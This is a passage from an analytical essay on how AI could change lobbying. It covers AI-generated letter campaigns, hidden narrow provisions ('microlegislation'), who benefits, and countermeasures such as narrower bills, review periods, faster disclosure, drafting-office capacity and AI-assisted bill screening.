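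A second case comes from the San Francisco Bay Area, whose air regulator was considering a rule to phase out gas water heaters. According to Green (2026), in *Chevron Gave $150K to Bay Area Group Accused of Using AI*, a software company that uses AI sent the regulator at least 85 letters, and the Bay Area Council, a business advocacy group, paid the company. In spring 2026, the regulator's staff recommended delaying the rule by a year. Chevron gave the council about $150,000 in the second quarter of that year. The council did not answer Green's questions about how it used the money, so nothing shows that Chevron's money paid for the letters.

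SEJ's news summary *How Mass Emails Eroded Support For A North Carolina Pipeline* suggests that a similar effort backfired in Forsyth County, North Carolina. The Carolina Political Review (2025) reports that, according to CiviClick's chief executive, a third party had hired CiviClick on behalf of Williams, a pipeline company. The county's seven commissioners then received hundreds of near-identical emails supporting a pipeline expansion. The sender's odd address made one commissioner, Dan Besse, suspicious before he opened a message.

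Flooding an agency with comments has less legal force in federal rulemaking. Marcum and Paine (2026), in *How Many Comments is a Lot?*, point out that the law doesn't require agencies to consider how many comments arrive, and emphasizes the substance of distinct arguments. An elected local board can count emails, and its members may worry about the voters who seem to have sent them.

All three campaigns were conspicuous attempts to sway a public decision, so they are poor models for microlegislation. Twenty thousand emails about an obscure tax exception would only make people read it. The quiet, targeted approach in the New York Times essay would suit a hidden amendment much better and would leave less evidence for a journalist to find.

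### No confirmed hidden provision

As of December 2026, there is no publicly confirmed case of a lobbyist using AI to place a hidden provision in a law. In 2023, Sanders and Schneier told The Washington Times that they had not seen lobbying firms use such tools. Three years later, Priestley told McQue that legislative policy staff were worried about AI-drafted amendments from lobbyists, but that she knew of no example.

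This absence is only weak evidence that it hasn't happened. A lobbyist who succeeded would have every reason to keep quiet, and a finished amendment doesn't show who or what wrote it. In 2023, members of a Brazilian city council passed an ordinance without knowing that ChatGPT had written it, according to Sanders and Schneier's 2025 essay on Schneier on Security. In that case a legislator had used the AI, but an outsider's draft could go unnoticed in the same way. The absence is stronger evidence against the most ambitious version of the argument, because if lobbyists were already placing AI-designed loopholes in dozens of legislatures, someone would probably have found one by now.

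### Who gains

When drafting becomes cheap, access becomes scarce by comparison, and the people who sell it can charge more. In the invented example, cheap drafting leaves the client an expected profit of $14,500. A lobbyist who is the only route to the committee chair could raise the price of access from $5,000 to $19,000 and still leave the client an expected profit of $500. Much of the benefit of AI would then go to well-connected lobbyists. Sanders and Schneier similarly predicted in the March essay that AI might put some strategists and message-writers out of work, but not the former members of Congress whom clients pay for their contacts.

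Large clients have other advantages. They can afford to lose $275,000 on an effort that is unlikely to succeed, and they have detailed private data on what a rule costs them. Nearly 90 percent of federal lobbying already serves corporate interests, according to Sanders and Schneier. In an interview with Jacobsen (2025), in *Rewiring Democracy*, Sanders again said that powerful people are better placed than others to get the most from AI.

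There is also a good case that well-organised groups with many members and little money could gain more from AI, relative to what they have now, than a corporation with its own legal department. Drafting costs hold back poor groups more than rich ones, because a company that can afford $50,000 for legal work already pays for it. A tenants' association with 3,000 members in one district and no lawyer can probably meet the local legislator for free, because its members vote there. AI makes the most difference to groups like this, which have access to legislators but can't afford drafting.

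Money may also matter less than people assume. In *Lobbying and Policy Change* (2009), Frank Baumgartner and colleagues followed 98 issues in Washington and found only a weak link between each side's resources and the outcome. Rich and poor groups often fought on the same side, and the existing policy usually stayed in place no matter who opposed it. If that held everywhere, cheaper lobbying for the rich would mostly lead to more failed attempts to change policy.

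It probably doesn't hold everywhere. Baumgartner and colleagues studied whole policy issues, where a threatened group can usually find allies and defend the existing rules. The reply to Munger's tug of war applies here too, since people can't oppose a change they haven't noticed. McKay's results, which are stronger for committee amendments than for floor votes, are consistent with this. Secrecy also helps a company seeking an exception for itself, but it is of little use to the tenants' association, which wants a benefit for thousands of people and needs them to know about it. AI could therefore help poorer groups in open lobbying and still favour rich ones in microlegislation.

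### What lawmaking loses

A law can benefit a narrow group and still be good. A town may need an exception to a water rule, and a legislature can reasonably grant it. Legislators grant such exceptions properly when they know who benefits and who loses, and can ask whether the benefit justifies the loss. If they can't tell whom a provision serves, they can't make that judgment, even if they read every word.

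The Massachusetts school-data bill shows what a committee would lose by not knowing who was behind a proposal. If it knew of Microsoft's role, it could have asked Google how schools would be affected, or looked for wording that protected pupils without favouring one supplier. It might still have approved the same sentence. If it didn't know, it would have heard one side of a commercial dispute and thought the issue was privacy. Voters also can't hold a legislator responsible for a favour that nobody has identified.

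Hidden provisions may also be hard to remove. Baumgartner and colleagues found that existing policy has an advantage, and this would protect a loophole once it became law. The loophole's beneficiary would also have a profit to defend.

Fake letters damage a different source of information. Writing to a legislator used to take some effort, so a pile of letters was a sign that people cared. Kreps and Kriner argue that language models weaken this signal, because officials have good reason to doubt all their mail once anyone can produce it without effort. This doubt mainly hurts people who have no lobbyist and rely on letters to be heard. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, told McQue that agencies may start to ignore comments if they can't tell which are real.

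Suspicion of AI lobbying can do harm even where no AI lobbyist has succeeded. Sanders and Schneier warn that people who fear manipulation may resist policy changes in general and add new hurdles to lawmaking. Those hurdles would stop some hidden favours but also make reforms harder to pass, including repeals of favours that earlier lobbyists won.

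## Countermeasures and the people who check bills

Sanders and Schneier thought AI lobbying called for reforms that people already supported as a check on human lobbyists, not for new defences. In their March 2023 essay on Schneier on Security, they recommended narrower bills, more time to review amendments, faster disclosure, and limits on former officials who lobby. In terms of the cost condition, these reforms either lower an amendment's chance of adoption or raise the cost of access, but none makes drafting more expensive or profits harder to estimate.

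### Why detecting AI text would achieve little

A legislature could instead try to detect AI-written amendments. Sanders and Schneier expect little from this, because detection methods tend to fall behind the models and a lobbyist would rework a model's draft before any legislator saw it. Even a perfect detector would identify only the writer of a clause, not the company that profits from it.

Detection software would also flag a lot of harmless text. The Economist's *Artificial intelligence is creeping into American lawmaking* (2026) cites a survey in which 44 percent of state legislative staff used AI at work in 2025, up from 20 percent a year earlier. The software may still be useful for research. Decker's *Who Uses AI in Congress?* applies it to Congress's output to study how members have adopted AI.

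Sanders and Schneier also considered software that would flag unusual lobbying spending connected to amendments that benefit the spender. They worried that the warning would come too late to prevent the damage. Its timing depends on when spending records become public, so this defence needs faster disclosure to work.

### Narrower bills

Omnibus and must-pass bills attract riders, provisions on a different subject from the rest of the bill. Gold (2026), in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*, reported in September that senators had earlier used the annual defence bill to secure AI companies a narrow exemption from antitrust law, which restricts cooperation between competitors. There is no sign that AI wrote the exemption.

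The idea was already public, because Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff had introduced a separate bill in July that appears to have the same aim. The Office of Senator Jim Banks' *Sens. Banks and Schiff Introduce Bill to Help American AI Companies* (2026) says the bill would let AI developers share information about threats such as model theft and coordinate their defences, while price-fixing would remain illegal. Google and several AI safety groups support it. PolicySoup's *S. 5105 (119th)* (2026) records that the bill went to the Senate Judiciary Committee, which handles antitrust law. A rider can avoid that committee, and once it is in the final defence bill, senators can no longer vote it down separately.

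Narrower bills would obstruct adoption, the third step of the imagined system, by taking away the broad bills that best suit the strategist's amendments. *Statement of Warren Burke, Legislative Counsel*, given to a House subcommittee in April 2025 by the head of the House Office of the Legislative Counsel, describes one such bill. The 2025 defence bill left committee with 1,008 pages. Members then filed more than 1,387 amendments, the House agreed to 338 of them, almost a quarter, and the bill grew to 1,484 pages. Most were presumably not favours to anyone, but a lobbyist would still prefer those odds to the odds of a separate bill.

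Restricting unrelated amendments could also block useful measures. The Institute for Law & AI points out that the Nunn-Lugar programme, which helped former Soviet states secure and dismantle nuclear weapons, began as a proposed amendment to a defence bill. Such restrictions also don't keep out every favour. Most US state constitutions already limit a bill to one subject, which should keep a clause about school software out of a farm bill but wouldn't keep an extra exception out of a bill about school software.

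### More time and public review

Sanders and Schneier want more time for public review and testimony between the introduction of amendments and the votes on them. They don't expect each legislator to read everything, so the delay is mainly for outsiders. It would obstruct the first step, which relies on readers not noticing that a change matters. Given two weeks, a competitor's lawyers might catch a clause that tired staff missed in one evening.

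This works best when a favour hurts someone in particular. Google, for example, had a strong reason to study the Massachusetts school-data bill. It works less well for a tax exception whose cost is spread over millions of taxpayers. McKay's theory predicts that money matters most for this kind of favour.

Exposure can defeat a proposal even when a rich coalition backs it. In December 2025 the White House's AI adviser, David Sacks, led a late push to add an override of state AI laws to the defence bill. Meta, OpenAI and Google had argued for a federal standard. Insurance Journal (2025) reports that the push failed despite support from Republican congressional leaders, after lawmakers on both chambers' defence committees resisted. But the proposal was far too prominent to hide, so its failure is weak evidence of how a waiting period would affect an obscure one.

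Waiting periods also slow good bills, and Sanders and Schneier themselves warn that extra friction favours the status quo. A legislator trying to repeal a loophole would have to wait as long as one trying to insert it.

### Fast disclosure

US states differ widely in what they require lobbyists to report. According to the essay on Schneier on Security, North Dakota requires reports only once a year, by which time the legislature has probably made its decision, and nine states don't make lobbyists report their pay. Many states also don't count public testimony as lobbying, so people who testify at a hearing may not have to report it.

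Sanders and Schneier propose that lobbyists publish, within a few days of a meeting, a short summary of what they asked for and why they think it serves the general interest. This would make favours riskier to sponsor and so harder to get adopted. Journalists or competing companies could also compare lobbyists' requests with the amendments before the vote, while legislators could still remove a clause. McKay made this kind of comparison, but long afterwards.

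A lobbyist could write the summary vaguely. Sanders and Schneier accept that companies won't be fully honest, but think a stated reason gives the public something to hold them to. The paperwork would burden a tenants' association more than a firm with a compliance department, unless the rule exempted unpaid volunteers.

Disclosure would also produce thousands of dated summaries of who asked whom for what, giving an AI strategist some of the data it lacks. The reform still seems worthwhile, because well-connected lobbyists already know much of this information and the public doesn't.

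### The revolving door

The revolving door is the movement of people between public office and lobbying. Limits on it would make amendments harder to get adopted by restricting access to lawmakers, which is where AI helps least. If cheaper drafting raises the price of access, it also makes lobbying jobs more tempting for people still in office.

US law already makes former House members wait one year, and former senators two, before they lobby Congress. But a former senator can advise a lobbying firm immediately after leaving office, as long as they don't contact anyone in Congress, and could tell the operators of an AI strategist which legislators listen to whom. Stricter limits would have to cover such advice. They would also make public office less attractive to some capable people and remove some lobbyists who understand the law they are trying to change. Sanders and Schneier add that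 successive Congresses and administrations would have to maintain and enforce the limits.

### The House's drafting lawyers

More time helps only if someone uses it to read the text. In the US House, the lawyers of the Office of the Legislative Counsel do much of the expert reading. According to Burke, they prepared 30,494 bills in the 118th Congress (2023–24), nearly three for each one that members introduced, and 21,484 amendments. The office had 68 attorneys in 2024, so that is about 380 drafts per attorney each year, or three every two working days.

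The office grew from 47 attorneys in 2018 to 78 in 2025, but 58 percent of the 78 had served less than ten years. The experts who draft in a field also have to train its newcomers, so new hires initially take up some of the time they are supposed to free. Roll Call's *Congressional agencies look for boost amid government downsizing* (2025) reports that Burke asked for $18.4 million for fiscal 2026, roughly 25 percent (about $3.7 million) more than before. That increase is very small compared with a federal lobbying industry worth billions.

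The office's mission is to help members express their policies clearly and faithfully, so it would not screen out favours even if it had enough lawyers. If a member wants an exception that happens to fit one company, a good drafter makes sure the exception works.

Committee staff and research agencies are better placed to ask who benefits, but both have shrunk. Noveck (2025) told a House committee that committee staffs are about 40 percent smaller than in 1980, and that expertise at Congress's research, audit and budget agencies has fallen by 45 percent since the mid-1970s.

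TaxProf Blog's *AI Slop Floods Legislative Counsel After Decades of Declining Congressional Capacity* describes how discussion of policy before drafting declined in tax law over the same decades. Ward Hussey, the House's main tax drafter for much of the postwar period, used to question staff about their policy choices and the alternatives before he wrote any text. In the mid-1990s, the House tax committee began to require finished wording before it debated a proposal, and outside groups began to supply more of the proposals. Using a chatbot to turn an idea straight into a bill removes what remained of the discussion between drafters and staff.

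### What AI drafts have done so far

In August 2026, Politico reported a complaint that AI-drafted bills take longer to fix than to write. The Next Web's summary of the report, *AI-drafted bills are swamping the House office that writes US laws*, attributes the complaint to one unnamed person who had advised the House's drafting office.

Burke was more cautious in his March 2026 testimony. He expected AI to increase the workload in the near term, and said that text from outsiders, whether written by a person or a computer, often takes significantly longer to review. Requests rose by 72 percent in the first 60 days of the Congress that began in January 2025, compared with the same days of the previous Congress, but by only 5.7 percent over the first 13 months. If AI is straining the office, the cause is more likely the quality of the drafts than their number.

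AI drafting errors are typically small. A model may confuse a tax credit with a deduction, cite the wrong section of a law, or define "state" as the 50 states and so exclude Washington, DC and tribal nations from a programme. In Schneier's terms these are bugs, but a deliberate exclusion could look the same. The more often AI makes such mistakes, the more easily a bill's sponsor can blame it for a deliberate gap in a definition.

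The best-known slip came in the summer of 2026, when the office of Representative Anna Paulina Luna, a Florida Republican, filed an amendment to the defence bill. The first line of its public summary contained a time stamp and the words "Claude responded", because a staffer had pasted in a chatbot's answer. Luna said she had not used AI to write the amendment itself.

The summary broke no House rule. House guidance lets staff use chatbots to help write a bill but not to finalise one, according to *Chatbots are doing the work of Congress with little oversight*, a Washington Post report in the Philadelphia Inquirer. Staff also may not give a chatbot constituents' personal information or use it for personnel decisions. Many staffers told the Post they didn't know the rules, and nobody it asked could name a case of formal discipline.

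The ban on finalising would do little against microlegislation. It governs House offices, not lobbyists, and a staffer who skims a lobbyist's AI draft and approves it has arguably complied. The draft might not get a legal review either. In 2025 the Office of the Legislative Counsel set up a "formatting only" service for members' offices that already have a draft and don't want a lawyer to examine its substance. The service saves lawyers' scarce time, but it also lets an outsider's text get an official format without legal review.

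All of this is evidence of open and often careless use of AI, not of hidden favours. A lobbyist who disguised an exception would also delete the time stamp. Politico found no entirely AI-written bill that had been put to a vote in either chamber.

### Using AI to check lobbyists and drafts

Some legislators already use AI to check bills and lobbyists' claims. Vermont representative Monique Priestley told The Economist that she checks lobbyists' claims with AI during committee hearings and has caught some of them lying. Kent Roe, a farmland appraiser who sits in South Dakota's House for up to 40 days a year, asks the chatbot Grok to look for constitutional problems in draft bills and for similar laws elsewhere. His state's legislature has about 60 staff to help with research and drafting.

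The answers aren't always reliable. Roe sometimes runs a prompt ten or a hundred times to see which answer is right. Repetition helps if the errors are random, but not if the model makes the same mistake every time. Nick Hoheisel, a Republican representative in Kansas, finds that models invent things most often when he asks about court cases.

Priestley told McQue that she regularly uses language models to summarise legislation. This carries a different risk, because a lobbyist can give a draft to the same public chatbots and reword it until their summaries leave out the important exception. A legislator would do better to ask directly which companies would gain and which would lose, and to compare the text with current law. The House's Comparative Print Suite already shows how a bill would change the US Code, and it returns an error instead of a guess when it can't place a change reliably.

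The Republican Study Committee, a group of conservative House members, has built a more specialised tool. Bloomberg Government's *House Conservatives Use ‘Byrd Bot’ AI Tool to Craft Budget Plan* (2026) reports that the "Byrd Bot" sifts documents and writes provisions that comply with the Senate's Byrd Rule. The rule requires provisions to affect the budget when they are part of certain budget bills that need only a simple majority in the Senate. A tool like this could warn legislators that a provision doesn't belong in the bill, but it could also help someone reword an unrelated favour until it qualifies. A tax break for one industry would probably qualify without rewording.

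A legislature could also run a loophole search like SocioHack's on a bill before passing it, when a drafter can still close a gap without another law. The search would need more than one round, since SocioHack's model mostly moved on to new loopholes after each patch. It could also miss microlegislation. An exception for "clinics licensed before 1990 in counties with under 20,000 people" does exactly what it says, and the reader has to find out that only one clinic fits.

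For that purpose, a rough screening tool could still save a lot of work. Suppose 20 of the defence bill's 1,387 amendments hide a favour, and a model catches 80 percent of those and wrongly flags 5 percent of the others. It would flag 16 hidden favours and about 68 other amendments, so staff would need to study 84 texts closely instead of 1,387. It would miss the other four favours. Staff would also have to decide which of the 16 were justified, because a narrow benefit isn't necessarily bad.

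### Whether attackers or defenders gain more

Sanders and Schneier have become more interested in how AI could help legislatures. In a January 2025 essay for Lawfare, they argued that it could help legislators write detailed laws themselves, leaving less for executive agencies to decide. Their book *Rewiring Democracy* (October 2025) also presents AI as a possible source of strength for legislatures. But they are still worried, and *Are We Ready to Be Governed by Artificial Intelligence?* (Schneier and Sanders, 2025) describes AI as changing government gradually and largely without the public's notice or consent.

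More detailed laws leave agencies and companies fewer vague phrases to exploit, but they also contain more definitions and exceptions where someone can hide a favour. A legislature that used AI only to write more text would make its own bills harder to check.

Lobbyists have some lasting advantages over the people who check bills. They know their client's finances, can test a draft privately against any public AI tool, and can try again in another state if they fail. A checker starts without knowing which of thousands of companies to look for, and the models that Le and colleagues tested often misjudged whom a policy affected.

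But the checker's task is easier in other ways. A checker only needs to recognise that a change helps someone in particular and ask the sponsor why, while a lobbyist needs to know how much money the change is worth. The checker also only has to screen the drafts that legislators have filed, whereas the lobbyist may have to search a million. A false alarm wastes part of a staff member's afternoon, which is a smaller loss than that of a lobbyist who has paid for access to pursue a worthless amendment.

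Once a text is public, AI could help defenders more than attackers, provided that somebody runs the checks before the vote. Congress isn't yet organised to do that. Charlotte Lee, who helped design the Comparative Print Suite, told Politico that members and interest groups can write with commercial AI tools that the House's drafting lawyers cannot use, though a group in their office is evaluating Microsoft Copilot. According to Bloomberg Government's *Congress Must Fund AI to Boost Its Research, Librarian Says* (2026), the Library of Congress asked in March 2026 for $5.4 million for an AI platform whose uses would include analysing legislative data for Congress's researchers.

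A newspaper, a competitor or a tenants' association could screen every amendment to a bill with an ordinary chatbot, without waiting for Congress to act, if it got the text in time. This makes a waiting period more useful than it was in 2009. People would need weeks to read 1,387 amendments, but software could produce a shortlist within hours. A delay of a few days might therefore expose most of what a much longer one would, while doing less to protect the status quo.
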